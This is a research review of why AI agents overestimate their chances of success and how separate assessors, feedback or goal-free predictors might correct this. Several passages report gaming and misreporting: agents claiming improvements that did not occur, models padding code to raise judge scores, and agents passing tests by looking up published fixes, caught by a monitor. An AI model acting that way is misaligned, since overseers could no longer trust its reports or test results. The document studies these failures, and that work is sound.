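Suppose an agent can think of five ways to repair the login service, and each has a true 50% chance of working. The agent estimates each chance separately, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Its estimates might be 43%, 47%, 52%, 55% and 64%. It picks the plan with the highest estimate, 64%, but that plan has a 50% chance of working.

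The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so:

Expected estimate for the chosen plan = 50% + 1.16 × 10 points ≈ 62%

The agent overestimates the chosen plan by about 12 points on average, although it has no general tendency to estimate too high. Its estimate for that plan is too low only if all five estimates are too low, which happens one time in 32. The average overestimate is about 6 points with two plans, 15 with ten and 20 with thirty.

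Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. Because the best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least the best option's true value. The average overestimate is therefore at least as large as the average loss from choosing the wrong option. *SAFER* (2026) applies this result to software that plans a car's movements. It also points out that choosing the highest estimate draws a planner towards actions it has little data about, because its largest overestimates tend to be there.

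The effect shrinks when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation of three options because the original figures were too small. The table shows some of the corrected results in percentage points, again assuming errors with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| True difference between each plan and the next best | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best plan |
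|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.5 points | 33% |
| 4 points | 7.8 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 2.1 points | 92% |
| 30 points | 0.7 points | 98% |

Smith and Winkler propose moving every estimate towards what one would expect before looking at the details. If the plans' true chances of success vary with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the agent should keep only s²/(s² + e²) of each estimate's distance from the average. In the example with five equal plans, s is zero, so every estimate moves to 50%. This is difficult to apply because the agent would have to know how much its plans really differ and how noisy its estimates are.

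### Overestimation in Q-learning

The optimizer's curse can build on itself when an agent learns from its own estimates. Q-learning is a method for learning by trial and error how valuable each action is. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. When the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent moves its estimate towards:

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′)

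Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and each update adds part of that excess to the estimate for an earlier action.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, for a gain of $0. After 100,000 rounds of learning, Q-learning's estimates were above $22 for every bet. With a different schedule for the size of its updates, they were still about $9.60. The errors could grow so large because the discount factor γ was 0.95, which means an excess of $1 at every step adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $20.

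Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences. It uses one set to pick the best-looking action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example of the five plans, an independent second estimate of the chosen plan would average 50%, because it wouldn't include the lucky error that got the plan chosen.

This method can underestimate the value of the *best* action, because the action with the highest first estimate is sometimes an inferior one, and the second estimate then reflects that action's lower value. This isn't a problem for a forecast, since the engineer wants to know the chance that the chosen plan will work, and the second estimate of that chance is right on average.

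The two estimates need separate errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-Learning* found that a neural-network version of Q-learning greatly overestimated values in some Atari games, and that a double version reduced the overestimates and played better. But according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the double version removes only part of the bias. The network that values the actions is an older copy of the one that picks them, so the two networks probably make many of the same mistakes.

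Using separate data may not be enough to prevent overestimates either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the winner's curse persists after the data are split, because the model fits a straight line to a relationship that isn't straight. The recommended option is at the far end of the line, where data are scarce. Its predicted benefit is large, but its real benefit is zero.

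### Does the curse apply to language models?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its current instruction and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's score on those questions with its accuracy on 600 others.

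The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 questions to choose between versions of the instructions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so a loop could report progress while adopting harmful changes. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

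These are measured scores, not probabilities that a model stated. The curse is a mathematical result for value estimates, but only a hypothesis for an agent's forecasts of its own success. The hypothesis assumes that the agent compares several plans, picks the one it rates highest and reports roughly that rating. A language model may instead use the first plan it generates.

The curse alone is also unlikely to explain the largest errors. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for finished patches were nearly 40 points too high. Picking the highest-rated of five equally good plans would produce an error that large only if the errors in the model's estimates had a standard deviation of about 33 points. Estimates that noisy should vary widely from task to task, but Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work were nearly all close to 100%.

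Selection may matter more when an agent also chooses its tasks. In the experiment where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose mathematical conjectures to work on, it kept only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. That rule favours conjectures whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

A direct test could have an agent list five plans, forecast the success of each, and then carry out either its favourite or one picked at random. If selection causes the overconfidence, forecasts for the random plans should be about right and forecasts for the favourites too high.

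### Training that rewards confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer should still guess, because the guess earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a patch either passes its tests or fails.

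"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average by answering.

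This argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't directly explain why their forecasts are high. An agent can attempt a repair and still forecast only a 20% chance that it will work. Pass-or-fail grading encourages the attempt, but the forecast doesn't affect the grade. This kind of grading would raise forecasts only if models that learned not to express doubt in their answers also expressed less doubt in their probabilities, which Kalai and colleagues didn't test.

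Training on human feedback gives language models a more direct incentive to sound sure. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even for answers that people had rejected. A language model could therefore raise its reward by sounding surer, without improving its answers.

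It is less clear how much this incentive changes models in practice. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those results are based on the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D, and the confidence a model states can differ from these probabilities.

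Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence by comparing two models trained on human preferences with their earlier versions. The trained versions gave high ratings more consistently, but their calibration didn't reliably get worse. For Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six sets of questions with two styles of prompt. For Mistral-7B, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

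Llama's results on school mathematics suggest why. When the model reasoned before answering, training on human feedback raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after. So its calibration improved because it got more answers right, not because its confidence fell. The model was already about as confident as it could be before this stage of training, at least on these questions. Its overconfidence may have come from an earlier stage, when it learned from example answers.

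These before-and-after comparisons cover GPT-4 and some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they may not describe current agents. OptimismBench has a newer comparison of raw text predictors with assistants, but its score can't detect optimism. Training can also have the opposite effect if developers reward accurate confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does.

### What the forecaster doesn't know

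A forecaster can lack information about a task without being overconfident. If it knows only that 30% of similar repairs succeed, it can forecast 30% every time and be right on average. Missing information causes overconfidence when the forecaster doesn't know that rate, or when the evidence it has is misleading.

Hidden tests can make forecasts too high when forecasters overlook some of the requirements being tested. Kaddour and colleagues gave forecasters read-only access to the code so that they couldn't see test results. Suppose a patch has to meet five independent requirements and has a 90% chance of meeting each. A forecaster who knows of only three will estimate 0.9³, or 73%, but the true chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Overlooked requirements can only lower the chance of success, so these errors don't cancel out.

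Sometimes the information is available, but the forecaster stops looking because the patch seems plausible. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a library website left an identifier out of its search results. The patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of default fields. Two reviewers could read the same code, and one gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The other, which was told to look for problems, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

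Agents may overestimate their success even more when they edit a patch until it looks right, because the remaining mistakes are ones they can't see. Another copy of the same model will probably miss many of them too. This would help explain why finished patches received such high forecasts, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't test it.

Agents also seem to underestimate how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, including a box-pushing puzzle and software repair. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked at each turn how much more of its budget, such as tokens or money, it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic.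 In runs that failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

An agent can underestimate how many steps it needs and still overestimate the total time, if it thinks each step takes as long as it would take a person. Lin and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the finding that agents overestimate how long their work will take. The result resembles the planning fallacy, in which people forecast from a plan that leaves out the obstacles, and it could occur even if the agent has no wish to finish soon.

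The forecaster may also expect an easier task. Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models, so a forecast that would be reasonable for an everyday repair can be far too high for a benchmark task. Suppose a model expects repairs to succeed 75% of the time and adjusts for only 30% of the difference between that figure and a task's true chance:

Forecast = 75% + 0.3 × (true chance − 75%)

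In an invented example, a task with a 30% chance of success gets a forecast of 61.5%, which is 31.5 points too high, and a task with a 95% chance gets 81%, which is 14 points too low. Real language models also seem to adjust too little for difficulty. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which models' calibration was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

### Telling the causes apart

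The possible causes predict different results on easy tasks, from outside assessors and after feedback.

| Possible cause | Forecasts on easy tasks | Forecasts by an outside assessor | Effect of feedback on past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best-looking plan | Slightly too high | About right, if the assessor's errors are independent | Smaller error, if the agent learns to discount its favourite plan |
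| Training that rewards confidence | High, and mostly right | Too high, if the assessor had similar training | Little change |
| A misleadingly plausible patch | About right, since most such patches work | Too high, if the assessor misses the same faults | Smaller error, if the agent learns to distrust appearances |
| Not knowing the usual success rate | Too low | Too high on hard tasks, if the assessor doesn't know the rate either | Forecasts move towards the true rate |

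In the preregistered study that compared easy and hard tests, models were substantially underconfident on the easy ones. This favours the explanation that models don't know the success rate, since neither selection nor a habit of sounding confident would explain underconfidence. Random error could also contribute to the underconfidence, because no forecast can exceed 100%.

Outside assessors overestimate success too. The forecasters in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident even before the agent had chosen a plan or written a patch that could mislead them. Gemini 3 Pro was also too confident about GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches. An error made only by the agent that chose the plan can't explain these forecasts. The assessors and agents may instead be overconfident because they had similar training or because none of them knew the success rate.

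Giving models feedback should distinguish between those two explanations, and Barkan and colleagues tested its effect. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short coding task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model had a record of its failures. They chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving the next one.

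Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the series, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's became somewhat less overconfident. Most models became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could solve, and some smaller ones became worse.

The models had at most eight results to learn from, though, which isn't many. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80% and gives that first estimate as much weight as eight observed tasks. After four successes in eight attempts, it should estimate (0.8 × 8 + 4) ÷ 16, or 65%. So a forecast that stays above 50% isn't clearly a mistake. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, which is harder to justify and fits a trained habit better than a lack of information. Sonnet 3.5 partly adjusted its forecasts, which suggests that it lacked information about its success rate and got some from the results.

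Telling a model the success rate directly would be a stronger test, because the model wouldn't have to infer it from a few examples. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, telling models their true chance of winning corrected their average opening bet. If forecasters on SWE-bench Pro were told that agents like them complete about 30% of the tasks and still forecast 70% on average, ignorance of the success rate couldn't explain the overestimate.

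## Does it help to separate the agent that acts from the one that assesses?

In Buehler and colleagues' experiment, students underestimated how long they would take to finish their work, but observers who made predictions for the same students did not. This suggests that it could help AI agents to have one agent, the actor, do the work and another, the assessor, estimate or grade its success. The assessor can differ from the actor in its instructions, its conversation, its model, the evidence it sees or the reward it was trained on. Each difference can remove some errors but not all of them.

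| What is separate | Errors this can remove | Errors this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Looking mainly for reasons to approve the work | Faults the model can't recognise |
| Conversation | Leniency towards the model's own earlier turn | Everything the model gets wrong in any conversation |
| Model | Self-preference, and mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that models share |
| Evidence | Trust in plausible work and false reports | Faults that the tests don't reach |
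| Reward | A bias towards success learned from being rewarded for it | Missing information |

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

The easiest change is to the instructions. In the ordinary version of their patch review, Kaddour and colleagues asked a model how likely a finished patch was to be correct. In another version, they told the model to look for problems before giving its estimate. Both reviewers used the same model as the actor, worked in a new conversation and could read the code but not run it.

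| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE), ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error (ECE), bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Average fall in the estimate, patches that passed | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Average fall in the estimate, patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
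| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The new instructions improved calibration for all three models but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. The estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high on average. Even Claude's Brier score, the best of the three at 0.26, was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

A reviewer's calibration can improve even if it learned nothing from its search. When only a third of patches pass, an overconfident reviewer can become better calibrated by subtracting 12 points from every estimate without opening a file. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether estimates fell more for patches that failed than for patches that passed, as they should if the reviewer was finding real bugs.

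GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good patches as for bad ones, so the bug search made the model more pessimistic without helping it tell them apart. Platt scaling worked much better, cutting the ordinary estimates' calibration error to 0.01, but unlike the bug-finding instructions, it needs a record of past results on similar tasks. A reviewer that lowers every estimate could also be too pessimistic on easy tasks, where most patches pass.

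Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed patches, and their AUROC rose. This suggests their searches found something, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 22 successful patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude, the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimates from before and after the work, which needs no new instructions. Taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but didn't improve on the ordinary review's AUROC. Taking the higher made calibration worse but gave the best AUROC for both models, at 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude. So the right rule might depend on whether an engineer wants realistic probabilities or wants to know which patches to check first.

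### What a second model can add

Kaddour and colleagues already had their reviewers work in a fresh conversation, so the next step is reviewing with a different model. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first, just as Double Q-learning needs two sets of estimates with separate errors.

Before the work began, the three models in that study made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Nearly all of them predicted success, and an engineer who relied on them would have been wrong on about 76 of every 100 tasks. With the bug-finding instructions, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those, so they were unanimous and wrong on about 27 of every 100 tasks.

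Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that the rate of false agreement depends on both how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap. Suppose each of two reviewers approves a share e of faulty patches, and a patch needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, a share e² of the faulty patches gets through. If they miss exactly the same faults, the share is e, the same as with one reviewer.

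In Kaddour and colleagues' study, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. If that counts as approval, two such reviewers with independent errors would both approve 52% of the failed patches (0.72²), while a single bug-finding reviewer approved 45%. When reviewers are this lenient, making one stricter can help more than adding another. Two independent bug-finding reviewers would both approve about 20%, but requiring both approvals would also reject more good patches.

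Real models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Song reports that in the study, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A more capable reviewer may therefore make fewer errors than the one it replaces, but its remaining errors may be more like the actor's.

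### Self-review compared with review by another model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checking model could improve another model's answers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Imagine asking a model for new answers until the checker approves one. The benefit is what they call verifier gain:

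Verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

A checker can approve nearly every right answer and still be useless if it approves wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the checker approves 54 of them along with 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 approved answers are right, or 73%, which is 13 points higher than without the checker. If it approves 36 of the wrong answers instead, 54 of the 90 approved answers are right, or 60%, the same as without the checker.

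Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having models of other families check them. Checkers approved more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the ones they were checking. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

Training in step-by-step reasoning reduced the benefit of self-checking. One explanation is that models trained this way already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model finds little that the first one missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

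Review by another model also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it.

The choice of reviewer also matters, as a study of newer models shows. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other model's without running them, and returned each program either unchanged or corrected.

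| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Passed after review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Having the other model review its drafts improved GPT-5.5's results but made Claude's worse. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working solution with a different method that failed. GPT-5.5 also improved a lot by reviewing its own drafts, and Claude's review of those drafts fixed only six more tasks overall. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence.

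These results don't isolate the ability to judge code, because the reviewer also had to write the final program. A strong reviewer could ignore the draft and solve the problem itself. Claude's pass rate after reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts was close to its rate when it worked alone, as we would expect if it sometimes did this. In a better test of assessment, the reviewer would only accept or reject each draft. Xiang and colleagues suggest that first asking the reviewer whether to intervene might also prevent some of the harmful rewrites.

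Song's experiment with errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing also used models from other developers as reviewers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, of 32.3%. That wasn't significantly better than the 28.6% Claude Opus 4.6 scored in a fresh review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored 24.0%.

Combining reviews had a clearer benefit. A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. But this comparison used the best of Claude's three fresh-review runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 on the 29 pieces where they could be compared. Some of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer.

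Which reviewer scored higher depended on the kind of work, although Song didn't test these differences for significance. The fresh Claude reviewer scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much lower on documents (24.5% against 42.1%). Reviewers from other developers also raised some false alarms. In 136 cases, they objected to a feature or tool related to the model that had produced the work, apparently because they didn't know it existed.

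### Letting the assessor see what happened

An assessor that only reads the work may accept the actor's mistakes because they look plausible. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that some models caught only half of the failures in about 1,300 recorded runs of agents using websites and computer programs. The models' written reasoning often justified both the flawed run and their own wrong verdict.

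*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether a better judge or better evidence would solve this problem. The agent repeatedly changed a piece of work whose success depended on the behaviour of simulated users, but it couldn't access the simulation. It reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse.

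One version of the system accepted whatever the agent reported, including harmful changes, and ended up losing 19% of the best result it had reached. Another used a strong judge that read the whole work, each change and its own past verdicts. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where the work contained the evidence of success, the judge accepted no false improvements.

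A third version accepted changes based on how the simulated users responded. It did about as well when the agent learned only whether a change had been accepted (an average result of 110) as when it also saw the measurements (113). This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes, not from giving the agent more information. However, the experiment was a small pilot, and it used the same measure to accept changes and to judge success. A real company may have to wait weeks to learn how users respond, and the answer may be unclear.

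Running a product gives an assessor some of this evidence sooner. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compared ways to judge web pages written by an AI model. A judge that read the code and looked at screenshots ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. The researchers then built a judge that planned clicks and other actions, ran them in a browser and scored recordings of the result. This judge worked better as a training reward. Models trained with judges that didn't interact with the pages learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without making the pages better.

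*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out two weaknesses of tests: running code can require a separate set-up for each task, and the tests may not distinguish good patches from bad ones. Reading a patch takes fewer resources but makes the assessor more sensitive to the patch's style.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the intended work, and an assessor that sees only the test result would miss this. *The Verification Horizon* reports that during training on software repairs, some agents looked up the published fix instead of working it out. On average across three benchmarks, 29% of runs passed the tests while using a shortcut that a monitoring program detected. After the researchers penalised these shortcuts in training, the figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. The researchers used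 the same monitor to identify shortcuts and to measure the improvement, so agents may have learned others that it didn't detect.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that used Claude in every role but kept each role's instructions, conversation and evidence separate. An engineer at the company had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test to pass.

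The system had three agents. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator built the application one feature at a time. The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, used it as a person would, and checked whether the features worked.

Before building each feature, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage of a project had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scored the product's depth, function, appearance and code. If any of these scores was low, the work went back to the generator with a list of faults. Agreeing on the criteria first makes it harder to lower the standard later to fit the generator's work.

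The evaluator was too lenient at first, even though it hadn't done the work. It found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the application anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious features. The engineer had to check its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revise its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable. Anthropic says that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work, but gives no measurements.

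The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by asking both to build a program for making retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system, which cost more than 20 times as much, produced a playable game, although a wall blocked the player's path.

This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The full system also had a planner, a specification with 16 features, a guide to visual design and a much larger budget. A single agent might have fixed the controls if it had received the same specification and 20 times as much computing. A fairer comparison would change only the evaluator, replacing it with the generator's own review. People who don't know which system made each program would then judge the results.

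The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.6. The engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check it only near the end. For tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. On harder projects it still found serious gaps. For example, in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button didn't record anything. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator couldn't judge how the music sounded.

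How much any assessor helps depends on how often the actor fails. If the actor fails half the time, a good check can prevent many failures, but if the actor fails one time in 50, 49 of every 50 checks have nothing to find. Developers therefore need to measure the benefit again whenever they change the model or the kind of task.

### A predictor without goals

All of these assessors could share a bias towards success that they learned in training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a separate predictor whose training never rewards success at tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea as "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

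The proposal is meant to prevent problems much worse than optimistic forecasts, such as an AI that deceives people to get what it wants. But it is also the most complete separation of actor and assessor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the predictor would work.

The predictor's training data would distinguish facts from claims. If an agent reports that "all tests pass", the data would record only that the agent made this claim, and the predictor would separately estimate the probability that the tests passed. This should help it avoid copying the optimism of the reports it learns from.

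Training would then push the predictor's answers towards the probabilities that follow from the data and its starting assumptions. Nobody would reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used its predictions. Those results could enter later training data, but only as facts to explain. Once the predictor was in use, ordinary software would query it for the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

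Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would allow serious harm despite this safeguard:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. It measures neither number, and it leaves parts of the design, including the method for separating facts from claims, as requirements for others to meet.

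When forecasting an agent's success, a predictor like this would avoid any bias that comes from rewarding success, but it could still be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty allows for mistakes caused by poor data, wrong assumptions or too little computing. For example, a predictor that lacked data on how often agents fail at a kind of repair could still greatly overestimate their chances of success.

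A forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose an engineer drops any task with a forecast below 20%, and the agent completes 80% of the tasks it attempts. A forecast of 0% would come true because the agent would never attempt the task, but a forecast of 80% would also be well calibrated, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible forecast, and that separate software, with rules people can inspect, choose which forecast to give.

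Critics also doubt that a predictor can be kept free of goals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader pointed out that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. Another replied that it matters how training selects the answers. If a company trains an AI to raise its share price, the AI learns to give whatever answers have that effect, whereas training for accuracy doesn't reward a predictor for adjusting its answers to what people will do with them. On this view, predictors and agents differ by degree, and training for accuracy makes an agent with its own aims less likely but doesn't rule it out.

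A predictor could still develop goals by accident. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor may be a model that plans towards ends, because planning is such a general skill. A reader objected that the argument starts with an agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers normally make predictors by fitting them to past observations. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a planner could arise, but argue that it would have to make a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to do serious harm. Their argument is less reassuring about a small bias in success forecasts, which wouldn't need coordinated errors.

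A predictor without goals may also be less capable. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system has to act in the world to learn what causes what, so a predictor that only observes will fall behind agents that experiment. This matters less for predicting whether an agent will succeed, because logs of past runs already record what agents tried and what happened next.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that in the short term companies could use the predictor to improve the monitors they already run on agents they don't trust. He no longer presents it mainly as a replacement for agents, and said he could have explained the idea better.

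## Can an agent learn to forecast its own success accurately?

Developers can try to improve the agent's own forecasts instead of adding an assessor. The simplest way is to show the agent how its earlier attempts turned out. Barkan and colleagues did this in the experiment with nine contracts, but every model's forecasts stayed too high. Some models still learned to choose which contracts to accept better than their forecasts would suggest.

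### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues selected 271 coding tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced a few tasks for two models released later. Each model worked through nine-task sequences covering all 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The model won or lost $1 on each contract it accepted, and it learned the results of only those contracts.

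Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average. A model that could tell the two kinds of task apart perfectly would average 50 cents per contract.

The prompt told the models that failing a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

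A little algebra shows how the successful models could earn more with hardly any gain in discrimination:

Average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

With experience, these models mainly learned to require a higher forecast before accepting a contract, which improved their decisions but didn't improve their calibration or discrimination much. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 5 cents per contract. If it accepts only the half it rates highest, it might take 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents. Its earnings can rise this way even if its forecasts stay too high and rank the tasks in the same order.

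### Do the stated numbers guide the agent?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked in each group for a cut-off probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. The best cut-offs matched nearly all of the models' decisions.

They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, then:

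p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

For a model with no money and a cut-off of 70%, setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar lowers utility about 2.3 times as much as gaining one raises it. By this measure, every model was averse to risk. Every model's utility also rose with money, which Barkan and colleagues count as a sign of rational choice.

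But that second check couldn't have failed. The equation can be rearranged as:

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If one extra dollar has a positive value, so does every other extra dollar, wherever the cut-off falls between 0% and 100%. The consistent cut-offs are therefore the evidence that the models' choices fitted their forecasts.

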